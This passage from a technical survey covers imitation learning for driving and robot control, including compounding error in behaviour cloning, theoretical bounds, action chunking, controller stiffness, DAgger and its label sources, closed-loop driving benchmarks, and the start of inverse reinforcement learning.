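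### The lane example, cloned

The lane demonstrator can bring the car back from any offset, but its recordings may not contain enough information to copy this behaviour. Suppose small bumps push the car up to 1 cm from the centre, and the recorded corrections contain about 1 cm of noise. The noise is then about as large as the corrections, so the data barely determine the gain k in the rule u = −kx.

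Suppose the fit gives the sluggish rule, u = −0.1x, instead of u = −1.0x. On the demonstrated states, this clone errs by at most 0.9 cm, which is less than the recording noise. If the offsets are spread evenly over the range, its root-mean-square error against the recordings is 1.13 cm, compared with 1.00 cm for the demonstrator's own rule. But on the road, the offset grows by 10% at every step, so 1 cm becomes about 117 cm after 50 steps.

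A fit this bad is uncommon. With ten recorded pairs, the standard error of k is about 0.55, and roughly one fit in fourteen gives a k below 0.2, where the car drifts away from the centre. With a hundred pairs, the standard error falls to 0.17 and such fits almost never happen. But if the noise is in the recorded offsets, least squares underestimates k however many pairs there are. With 1 cm of noise, the estimate settles at 0.25, which is barely enough to bring the car back.

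The quadratic bound isn't useful in this example. In the bound, ε is the rate of wrong actions, and the clone's action is slightly wrong at almost every step, so ε is about 1. T²ε is then far above the maximum possible total cost of the task.

### When a longer task does no extra harm

Foster and colleagues prove that a clone trained with log-loss need not get worse as the horizon grows. A simplified version of the argument assumes a deterministic demonstrator and a finite list of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own. Log-loss is infinite for any candidate that gives zero probability to a recorded action, so training rejects it. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator at some point in a fraction p of runs matches all n recorded runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 recorded runs, there is at least a 95% chance that every remaining candidate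 departs from the demonstrator in fewer than 1% of runs.

The horizon doesn't appear in this calculation because a longer task gives a bad candidate more chances to go wrong but also makes each demonstration more likely to show that the candidate is bad.

If R is the most reward that a run can lose, the expected loss is on the order of R × log(number of candidates) / n. Several conditions lie behind this result:

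- The set of candidate policies must contain the demonstrator's policy, an assumption known as realisability.
- The same parameters must serve at every step, as they do when one network drives the whole route. A separate policy for each step brings back a factor of T.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows linearly.

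Errors can grow faster when the demonstrator acts at random. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can then be unavoidable if the total reward grows with the horizon, although a condition similar to recoverability restores linear growth.

Foster and colleagues lengthened two tasks, the simulated two-legged robot Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, while keeping the total reward on the same scale. The gap between clone and demonstrator stayed the same on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider. The researchers still expect instability in practice, and they consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain it.

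### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Steering angles, thrusts and doses are real numbers, and a clone can get close to the demonstrator's value without matching it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of learning a one-variable function with a limited slope from n noiseless samples. The error can shrink like 1/n, but the chance of an exact match at a new point can remain zero.

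The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns systems that seem easy to control. They construct systems that are stable both when left alone and under the demonstrator, meaning that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by some constant factor at every step. The theorem applies to smooth, memoryless clones that are either deterministic or add the same random noise in every state. For any method of training such clones, the cost on at least one of these systems grows like 1.05 to the power T times the smallest achievable error on the demonstrator's states, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, the factor is about 130. The result also covers inverse and offline reinforcement learning if the learner has only the demonstrations and makes no new trials.

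The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. With one of the parameter choices that Simchowitz and colleagues allow, they look like this, where x and y are the state and u and v the actions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Demonstrator's u | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Demonstrator's v | 0.3x | 0 |

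In both systems, the demonstrator brings x to zero in one step and multiplies y by 0.6. If the demonstrations start at x = 0, the two sets of recordings are identical. They pin down the response to y, which is u = −0.3y, but contain nothing about the response to x. A clone that fits them therefore uses u = ax − 0.3y with an arbitrary a, and x evolves as

x_next = (1.2 + a)x in system A, and x_next = (a − 0.95)x in system B.

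For x to shrink, system A needs an a between −2.2 and −0.2, and system B needs one between −0.05 and 1.95. No value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes x grow by 7.5% per step in either system. (The general formula in the proof gives a slightly weaker 5%.)

Both systems settle down without control. In system A, x and y keep each other from growing. The clone copies the correction of −0.3y perfectly, but this correction cancels the effect of y on x, so x grows on its own.

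The full construction also needs something to push x away from zero. Some runs start in a separate region, where the demonstrator's action is a curved function that the clone can only approximate. The approximation error becomes the first nonzero x, which the clone then amplifies.

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on a system built this way. As the ordinary clone trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the penalty it incurred when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system damps random errors but the clones fed their own errors back into it. An engineer who knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by rejecting every clone that destabilises the system. The penalty for a clone that passes this check is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations.

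Systems that are unstable when left alone are harder still. For these, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors grow as 2 to the power T, again up to a ceiling, for every kind of policy, including random ones and ones with memory. Ten steps are enough to multiply an error by about a thousand. The proof requires a state with enough dimensions, so it does not cover the one-dimensional lane, but the result is a warning for machines such as rockets, which tip over without active control.

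There are two ways around the bound for stable systems, and one is to collect better data. If the demonstrator's states are spread smoothly in every direction, the cost of plain cloning grows only linearly with the horizon. In the example, a few demonstrations with x away from zero would show whether the demonstrator uses −1.2x or 0.95x. This also works in systems that are unstable on their own, as long as the demonstrator stabilises them.

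The other is a more complicated policy. A clone with memory could watch how x responds to its last action, work out which system it is in, and correct x accordingly. The construction can also fail for policies whose randomness depends on the state, or whose actions change abruptly between nearby states. Diffusion policies have this state-dependent randomness, so they may help even when there is only one correct action to copy. In the experiments, a diffusion policy beat the ordinary clone, and executing four or eight actions at a time helped further.

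### Why both results hold

Foster and colleagues bound the probability that a clone ever departs from the demonstrator. With continuous actions, a clone of a deterministic demonstrator usually departs at the first step of every run, which makes the probability 1 and means the bound guarantees nothing. The outcome then depends on the size of the departure and how the system responds to it, which Simchowitz and colleagues study.

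Rounding the actions doesn't remove the difficulty. If a controller can only steer in steps of 1 cm, a clone can match the rounded action exactly, but the rounding introduces an error of up to half a centimetre. An error of half a centimetre that grows by 5% per step reaches 66 cm after 100 steps.

| Result | Conditions | Growth of the clone's cost with the horizon T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Average error probability ε per step on the demonstrator's states | At most T²ε |
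| Foster and colleagues | Log-loss, one realisable policy for all steps, deterministic demonstrator | None if total reward is bounded, linear if every step can earn reward |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable system | Smooth clone without memory, continuous actions | At least like 1.05 to the power T in the worst case |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable system | Any clone, continuous actions | At least like 2 to the power T in the worst case |
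| Simchowitz and colleagues, well-spread data | Smooth clone, demonstrator that stabilises the system | At most linear |

The exponential results apply to the hardest system in a family, and most machines may be much easier. Foster and colleagues saw no growth on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Hard cases still matter for a safety argument, because the recordings alone may not show whether the machine is one of them.

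### Action chunking

Most current robot policies predict a sequence of actions from one observation and execute several of them before taking another observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this action chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough. During a chunk, the clone cannot react to its own errors, so it cannot amplify them, and the system has time to damp them.

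Suppose a clone in System A copies the response to y perfectly but ignores x. If it picks a new action at every step, x grows by 20% each time and reaches 237 times its starting size after 30 steps. If it instead plans a whole chunk of actions from the first observation, its corrections no longer follow y from step to step, and x and y can limit each other's growth again. x is still 58% above its starting size after 8 steps, but it is 7% below after 20 steps and down to 47% of its starting size after 30. The error can therefore still grow if the chunk is too short.

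Chunking is the wrong remedy for errors in lane keeping, because an uncorrected offset keeps growing. It usually suits robot arms better, because their policies typically output a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the joints there, which makes the combined system stable. Chunking also delays reactions. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres during a half-second chunk without reacting to anything that enters the road in that time.

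Chunking works well in practice, but researchers dispute why. A common explanation is horizon reduction. A 200-step task in chunks of 20 has ten decisions, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this and other explanations on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions at a time, then ran the same networks as delayed policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier.

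The delayed policies matched or outperformed the chunked ones, although they made as many decisions as an ordinary clone. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the benefit does not require horizon reduction. They find that chunking does reduce compounding error, but in many settings acting on old observations also reduces it enough.

Part of the reason seems to be that human demonstrators take time to react. In the Libero-90 data, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one did. An ordinary clone models the response as instant, so it cannot represent this delay.

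Delay didn't explain everything, so Lazzati and colleagues propose that a network predicting 20 actions also acts like an ensemble, a group of models whose separate errors partly cancel. Such a network learns 20 different relationships between observations and later actions. Choosing the delay at random at each step matched chunking in every simulated and real setting they tried. Explicitly training a group of delayed policies beat chunking in many of those settings.

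These findings are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which shows that chunking is sufficient in stable systems even when the demonstrator reacts instantly. The Libero-90 experiments concern why chunking helps when the demonstrators are people. Neither the theorem nor the experiments give a reason to expect chunking to work in a system that is unstable on its own.

### Noise during the demonstrations

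For systems that tolerate less error, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the executed actions in some of the demonstrations, while recording the actions the demonstrator intended. The noise pushes the machine off course, so the recordings include the demonstrator's recoveries.

In the lane example, adding 10 cm of noise to each correction spreads the offsets over about 10 cm on either side of the centre. Ten recorded pairs now give an estimate of k with a standard error of about 0.03 instead of 0.55, even though the recordings are as noisy as before. A clone fitted to these pairs almost certainly returns to the centre.

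The noise can be the same size in all directions and needn't disturb every part of the state. Like a clone's errors, it enters the system through actions, so both push the machine toward the same kinds of states. The theory still assumes that the demonstrator can recover from these disturbances.

Zhang and colleagues tested noise on two simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, adding enough noise improved the clone about as much as methods that consult the demonstrator again over several rounds. On Humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than those methods, which did worse when a poor early policy collected the next round of data.

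Disturbances can be added while the data is being recorded only if the risk is acceptable. Letting a car wander 10 cm on a test track is a minor risk, but deliberately giving a patient the wrong dose is unacceptable. When the demonstrator is an algorithm such as model predictive control, the engineer can add the disturbances in simulation.

### Stiff and soft low-level controllers

The low-level controller that makes a robot arm stable also determines how strongly it responds to the clone's errors. For each joint, it computes roughly

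torque = K_p × (target position − actual position) − K_d × velocity.

K_p sets the stiffness, or how hard the joint pulls toward its target, and K_d sets the damping. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) found that behaviour cloning works best with low stiffness and high damping.

To isolate the effect, Bronars and colleagues recorded demonstrations as torques, then calculated the target positions that would have produced the same motion at each controller setting. The clones therefore learned from nearly identical movements and differed only in the actions they had to predict. The finding goes against common practice, since the arms in several large public datasets appear to use stiff controllers. A study with 12 people and 1,297 trials found no loss of efficiency when operators used soft controllers to give demonstrations.

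*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) describes this growth mathematically. An error in the target position enters the torque multiplied by the stiffness, K_p, and the damping, K_d, then absorbs the resulting motion. For a single joint with independent random errors, the long-run variance of the position is proportional to K_p / (2K_d), so the position varies more when the joint is stiffer or less damped.

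Seo then trained clones to pick up a can in simulation at four settings. A run counted as a failure if the joints strayed too far from the demonstrator's path.

| Controller | K_p / K_d | Error on held-out demonstrations | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, high damping | 1.8 | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, high damping | 3.5 | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, low damping | 7.1 | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, low damping | 14.1 | 0.270 | 89.3% |

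The clone with the lowest prediction error failed most often, while ranking the four clones by their ratio of stiffness to damping gives the correct order of failure rates. A soft controller needs a target far from the joint's current position to produce the same torque, which makes prediction harder, but each prediction error also produces a smaller push. The percentages come from one task and three training runs per setting, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

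The best controller setting for cloning is not necessarily the best for other purposes. Bronars and colleagues found that stiff controllers with high damping made it harder to move a policy from simulation to a real robot, and that reinforcement learning could succeed at any setting after some retuning.

### Data coverage in CARLA

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, tried to cover the road systematically. The demonstrator was the simulator's autopilot, which picks its turns at random, so recordings of ordinary driving contain an uncontrolled mix of turns. For each possible starting point, Kieto's program listed the turns available at the next junction and kept a 30-second recording only after checking which turn the autopilot had made. It also shifted the car's starting position sideways by up to 25 cm and its heading by up to 3 degrees, so every recording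 began with a small correction.

The dataset contained 448 recordings, or about 3.3 hours of driving. Although turns were balanced across recordings, 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording going to and from the junction. Prediction error stayed about twice as high on right turns as on straight roads.

The clone drove for hours without a collision on familiar and new routes, and it also drove in a town that was absent from its training data. It made 20 decisions per second, or 72,000 per hour. If one in 10,000 had been an error it could not recover from, its chance of finishing an hour would have been less than one in a thousand. The clone must have recovered from nearly all its errors, so the worst case behind the quadratic bound did not apply to these drives.

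The evidence is weaker than it sounds, as Kieto acknowledges. The driving results are the author's observations, with no logged scores, and the roads had no other traffic or pedestrians. The clone also received points along the lane centre, calculated from the simulator's map and the car's exact position, and the camera images showed markers for these points. This made returning to the lane much easier than with a camera alone.

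The project also does not show how much the better coverage contributed. An early version trained on about seven minutes of manual driving followed the road but crashed in roughly one run out of ten. The later version had more data, which was also better planned, and Kieto did not compare the two versions under controlled conditions. The final clone sometimes returned to the road after leaving it altogether, although its demonstrations started at most 25 cm off centre. Kieto proposes measuring this ability to recover by starting the car up to 3 metres off centre and 30 degrees off course, but has not yet run the test.

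## Training the imitator on the states it reaches itself

Adding noise to the demonstrations can teach a clone to recover from its mistakes, but the engineer has to guess which ones it will make. DAgger avoids this guess by collecting labels for the states the clone itself reaches. Later methods mostly change who supplies these labels, because people are slow to label thousands of states and a half-trained policy is dangerous on a real road.

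### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues begin with an ordinary clone and then repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the demonstrator for the correct action in each of these states.
3. Add the new pairs to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

The policy's actions move the machine, and the demonstrator's answers serve only as labels. In early rounds, the demonstrator may also carry out some of the actions, which keeps a poor policy from filling the data with states a better one would never visit. The demonstrator's share of the actions has to fall towards zero over the rounds. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

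In the lane example, an offset of 1 cm grows to about 50 cm in 41 steps under the sluggish clone, u = −0.1x. At 50 cm the clone corrects by 5 cm, but the demonstrator, asked about the same state, gives a correction of 50 cm. The ten original pairs left the gain k uncertain by about 0.55. The 1 cm of noise in the labels is small next to 50 cm, so this one new label determines k to within about 0.02. Refitting to all eleven pairs gives a k of almost exactly 1.0, because the new pair has more than 99% of the weight.

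The car did not have to drift that far. A label at 10 cm would determine k to within about 0.1, which is easily accurate enough to bring the car back.

DAgger can also reveal that a clone relies on a false cue. In the crosswind example, the clone that infers the wind from its own previous correction outputs a correction of −x when it drives, while the demonstrator would choose −x − w. After one round of labels, only the formula that uses the car's motion fits all the data.

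Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. The policy was a linear function of the image pixels. In each round, a human supplied steering labels for one lap, or about 1,000 images. A clone trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

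In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the plain clone never learned how to get away from one and often stayed stuck. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states. DAgger travelled an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. The average rose to 3,030 when the planner also made half of the moves in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on.

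### The regret argument

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, in which a learner chooses a policy in each round before seeing its loss. The learner's regret is the average loss of the policies it chose minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A method is called no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

For DAgger, the loss in round i measures disagreement with the demonstrator on the states that the policy of that round, πᵢ, visits:

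ℓᵢ(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from the states that πᵢ visits.

The learner's own loss in that round, ℓᵢ(πᵢ), is therefore its error on the states it reaches itself, which ordinary cloning never measures. If γ_N is the regret after N rounds and ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the collected states, then

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

At least one member of any group is no worse than the average, so at least one of the N policies has an error of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states. It need not be the last one, which is why the algorithm ends with a validation step. (The formula leaves out a small extra term for rounds in which the demonstrator also acts.)

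Retraining on all the data collected so far is one way to get low regret. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that any no-regret method works, including gradient descent on each new batch, which is more practical for large networks.

To turn this error rate into a cost, Ross and colleagues imagine a run in which the policy acts for a while and then hands over to the demonstrator. Moving the handover one step later adds cost only if the policy errs at that step. If one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards, adding up all T steps gives

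J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is now the policy's error rate on its own states. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 0.3, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound for cloning.

The bound grows linearly with the horizon only if u stays small. In the lane, a wrong action that leaves the car 10 cm off centre adds 10 + 2 + 0.4 + … = 12.5 cm of offset in total, however long the drive is. If the same action makes the car hit a barrier and every later step counts as a failure, u is about T and the bound is quadratic again.

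Three other conditions limit the guarantee:

- One policy must be able to match the demonstrator on all the collected states, good and bad. If it lacks an input that the demonstrator uses, ε_N stays high however many labels it gets.
- The proof for full retraining assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not strictly cover modern driving models.
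- The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT if each round has unlimited runs, and as fast as u²T² in the basic analysis with only a few runs per round. Practical projects use far fewer rounds than this, such as the 20 in the kart experiment.

### Who supplies the labels

*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025) sorts closed-loop training methods partly by where the actions come from (the policy itself or perturbed demonstrations) and partly by what produces the response to them (the real world, a simulator or a learned world model).

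| Variant | Who supplies the label | Whose mistakes the data contain | Risk while collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or pushes during demonstrations | The demonstrator, by recovering | Ones the engineer chose | Damage, if the machine is real |
| Recorded scenes redrawn from a shifted position | Geometry or the recorded path | Ones the engineer chose | No physical risk, but the image or label may be wrong |
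| DAgger with a human | A person who labels the learner's states | The learner's | A half-trained policy controls the machine |
| Human takeover | A safety driver | The learner's, up to the takeover | The driver may react too late |
| Automatic teacher | A program or policy with extra information | The learner's | No physical risk in simulation, but the simulator may be wrong |
| Guided rollouts | The policy itself, steered towards a human recording | The learner's, but only near the recording | No physical risk in simulation, but labels get worse far from the recording |

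**Perturbed demonstrations**, which include Pomerleau's shifted images, are the oldest variant. They are easy to produce, and redrawing a scene puts nobody in danger, but the learner may make mistakes that the engineer did not think to include.

In a **human takeover**, the safety driver grabs the wheel when the policy errs, and the driver's actions from then on become new demonstrations. The driver can feel the effect of each correction. With DAgger, a human has to give the right steering angle while the car does something else, so they can't feel what the correction would do. However, takeovers provide no labels for the moments just before the driver intervenes, when the policy made its mistake.

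The timing of a takeover affects safety. In the lane example with limited steering, a driver who takes over at an offset of 10 cm provides a label good enough to fix the gain, but one who waits until the offset is past 1.5 metres cannot bring the car back. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) adds that valid demonstrator or takeover signals are hard to obtain for large-scale driving.

**Automatic teachers** can label as many states as needed. They usually have privileged information, such as the exact positions of all cars. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator that draws no images. The camera-based learner then drove in a slower simulator built from real driving logs. At each state the learner reached, the program copied the scene into the fast simulator, and the teacher drove on from there. The teacher's path became the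 label for that state.

The teacher in OPTED had practice in recovering from mistakes, because its training runs continued after a collision or a departure from the road, with a penalty at every step. Training on its labels raised one learner's driving score from 26.5% to 41.8% and another's from 3.9% to 37.1%. But the first learner's at-fault collisions also rose, from 10.2% to 23.4%, so the overall score is not enough for a safety case. A policy that stalls or leaves the road early has less time to hit anything, which may explain part of the increase.

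A teacher with privileged information can also produce labels that the learner cannot infer from its own observations, such as braking for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) aligns the teacher's field of view with the learner's. It also requests labels only in states that the teacher can solve, and checks the teacher's answer by simulating it forward. This check assumes that other road users do not react over a short period, and the method depends on the CARLA simulator.

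**Guided rollouts** need no separate teacher. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's own closed-loop runs as new demonstrations. In Da Col and colleagues' description of these methods, the policy proposes several continuations and trains towards the one closest to the human's recorded behaviour. An earlier version, *Closed Loop Supervised Fine Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025), reduced collisions by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9% in a planning task. According to its abstract, *RoaD* needs orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning.

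The human recording provides good labels only when the learner is near the recorded path. If the learner stops for longer than the human did, it ends up behind the recorded car, perhaps at a light that has since turned red, and the recorded path no longer gives the right action. Da Col and colleagues argue that these labels become more biased as the policy moves away from the recording. In their comparison, a version of RoaD scored 32.9% and 30.7% on the two learners, below their own method, but it also had lower collision rates.

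Most of this work uses scenes reconstructed from real camera recordings, so the learner gets realistic images even from places the original car never went. A learned world model, a network that predicts the next images or an internal summary of them, could replace the reconstruction. Both methods keep a bad policy off the road while it learns, but if the predicted response to its actions is wrong, the labels are attached to states that would not occur on a real road.

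Another approach needs no new labels. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) train five clones on resampled versions of the demonstrations and penalise the learner whenever the clones disagree strongly. In the lane example, clones fitted to ten pairs each would differ by about half a centimetre at an offset of 1 cm and by about 27 cm at 50 cm, so their disagreement marks the states the recordings do not cover.

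In a simulated car race with a single demonstration, this method beat the best clone by 61% or 112%, depending on the demonstrator. With 20 demonstrations the advantage shrank, and in one case a plain clone did about 7% better. Petrazzini and Antonelo picked the best version of each learner by its true race score, so the method used a little outside information. The method teaches the learner to stay near familiar states but does not provide correct actions for unfamiliar ones.

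### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

If a policy's main weakness is its response to its own errors, tests on recorded states should miss it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence of Expert*, found that the planners with the best open-loop accuracy often do not drive best in closed loop. Closed-loop scores often peaked early in training, while open-loop error was still falling. Copies of a planner that differed only in random seed had almost the same open-loop loss but drove very differently.

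In Da Col and colleagues' results, further cloning cut one learner's open-loop error, the average distance between its plans and the human path, from 4.34 metres to 0.60, but its closed-loop score fell from 26.5% to 12.8%. Further cloning improved both measures for the other learner, so a lower open-loop error can accompany either better or worse driving.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, studied the gap using right-angle turns at junctions. They took 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real drives: 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM, where each turn has eight slightly different starts. A turn fails if the car leaves the road, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Running a red light or crossing a lane marking doesn't count as a failure.

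NAVSIM never lets a model act on its own errors. The four released models with a score on its current version planned 86% to 95% of turns correctly there, under a stricter rule. In closed-loop tests, six released models passed an average of 36% of turns.

| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4% | 9% | 57% |
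| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' policy | 88.7 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Part of the difference arises because NAVSIM's turns are easier. In about half of them, the car is already turning when the test starts, so a model only has to continue. The closed-loop figures also depend on the simulator. Models whose developers had trained or reported on one of the benchmarks passed 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two.

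Other traffic was rarely the problem, since at-fault collisions with vehicles made up only about a tenth of the failures. Most of the models were also generally capable of driving. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and the researchers' own policy completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches of the same length on Odyssey.

### A few degrees at the junction

Gao and colleagues used the eight HUGSIM starts to pair a success with a failure by the same model on the same turn. The starts differed by up to half a metre sideways, 3 degrees in heading or 1 metre per second in speed, and one was farther back. For most models, between 23% and 41% of turns had both successes and failures. The models had removed the heading and speed differences by the time they were ten metres from the junction. In 82% of pairs, the failing car's heading was farther from the human's than the successful car's was five metres into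 the junction, compared with roughly half of pairs before the entry.

To test whether heading error causes failures, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to turns that a model normally passes. When they rotated it towards the inside of the turn, garage failed 3 of 17 turns and their own policy failed 5 of 27. When they rotated it outwards, WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44. Rotating each model's car in the opposite direction caused no failures, and moving the car 5 cm sideways as a control caused only 1 failure in 176 runs.

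The control shows that disturbing the car is harmless in itself, but the disturbance is mild. An uncorrected 4-degree heading error puts the car 70 cm off course after ten metres, so the comparison does not rule out that larger position errors also matter.

The reverse experiment is more convincing. The researchers took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human path. The median rotation was only 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 on Odyssey. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3. Also correcting the car's sideways position rescued no more. The method identifies the missing correction, but it can't be used on the road because it needs the human's path.

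These failures only partly fit the account of compounding error. Inside junctions, garage's plan went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when it drove itself. But the models did not have to reach unfamiliar positions before they went wrong. At the first bad plan, the car was usually within about half a metre of the human path, closer than the cars were on turns they completed cleanly.

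### Teaching a lane-keeping model to turn

Gao and colleagues then tried DAgger on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane but has not learned to turn at junctions. They froze the part that processes images and trained 5% of the parameters. An offline stage on human driving logs raised the model's pass rate in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. In the closed-loop stage, the policy drove in AlpaSim training scenes and a program labelled the states the policy reached, which raised the rate to 76%. Together, the two stages also raised the rate from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, two simulators the researchers did not use for training.

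In *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the program makes its labels by using an exact map to calculate a smooth path back to the line the human kept. The return takes 2 to 3 seconds and stays within a limit on sideways acceleration. The labels correct only the path and never include an instruction to slow down.

When Gao and colleagues removed the labelled samples, the pass rate fell by 9 percentage points on AlpaSim, 14 on Odyssey and 15 on HUGSIM. The whole closed-loop stage had added 25 points on AlpaSim. Some of the remaining gain may come from other training on the policy's own states, which penalised plans that came too close to obstacles or the road edge. On Odyssey, the closed-loop stage mainly helped the car reach junctions. On the turns that the car reached both with and without this stage, the gain was only about 2 points and could be chance.

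The missing speed labels matter for safety. DAgger taught this car to steer, but a separate set of rules controls its speed, partly from the model's estimate of the car ahead. According to *Lao Siji*, removing the limit based on that estimate raised the number of scenes lost to front collisions from 15 to 76 out of 433.

### Recovery data that did not transfer

The heading experiments suggested pushing the car off its line at junctions and training the policy on the return to the line. After this training, the policy recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long without the new data. But it did not pass more ordinary turns on any of the three benchmarks, and on HUGSIM it lost 17 percentage points.

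In training, the navigation route ran exactly along the correct lane, so the policy learned to recover by following the route. Odyssey's routes can be metres off the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the policy had driven cleanly before the extra training, it now completed only 2 with the benchmark's own route, but 11 with an accurate one.

Gao and colleagues then shifted the route at random during recovery training, which removed the dependence on it. Two policies trained this way from three seeds passed 8 to 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than before. But the gain was not distinguishable from chance when compared with a control trained for just as long on the old data. Without the control, they would probably have attributed the effect of longer training to the recovery data.

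This result shows that a policy's success at repairing injected errors is weak evidence that it can repair its own. Recovery data may still be useful, because the policy had already been through DAgger, the longer control used only one seed, and noise in the demonstrations did help the plain clones in Zhang and colleagues' robot experiments.

Every version scored well below the recorded human drive, but that is an imperfect baseline. The replay can't react to the cars that HUGSIM inserts, and all its failures there are collisions with them. On Odyssey, it fails when a corner of the car crosses the mapped road edge, always by less than 80 cm. It scores perfectly on AlpaSim because the scenes there were built from the same drives. A fair comparison needs people to drive these turns in the simulators, which Gao and colleagues plan to arrange.

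### What the demonstrator must be able to answer

DAgger requires an available demonstrator. This is easy to arrange when the demonstrator is a program and the learner drives in simulation, but getting thousands of labels from a surgeon or a test pilot is expensive.

The demonstrator must also know what to do in bad states. A commuter may drive well but not know how to correct a skid, so the labels can be poor where the learner needs them most. A numerical controller has a similar limit, since its model of the dynamics may be wrong far from normal operation. The program in *Lao Siji* gives no corrective path if the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off, or if it finds no feasible way back. This avoids teaching bad corrections but leaves the policy with no examples for those states.

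Labels don't help in states from which recovery is impossible. Once the lane car with limited steering is more than 1.5 metres off centre, even the demonstrator's best action only slows the drift, so the useful labels are those for states before that point.

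## Inferring the reward behind the demonstrations

A label from DAgger gives the right action for one state on one machine. A learner that knew what the demonstrator was trying to achieve could calculate the action itself, even in states nobody had labelled and on machines nobody had used for demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that aim as a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell describe the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also identify the central difficulty, which is that the same behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. It hardly matters which one the learner picks on the original machine, but on a different machine a bad choice can remove the whole benefit of inferring a reward.

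### A cost for the lane car

Suppose the lane demonstrator minimises the total, over a long drive, of the cost

c = qx² + ru²,

where q is the price of being off centre and r the price of steering. An engineer who knows the dynamics can work out which prices make the demonstrator's gain of 1.0 optimal. Write Px² for the lowest total cost from offset x onwards. The best action minimises ru² + P(1.2x + u)², which gives

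k = 1.2P / (r + P).

With k = 1.0, P must be 5r. The total cost from x must also equal the cost of this step plus the cost of the rest, so

P = q + r + 0.04P,

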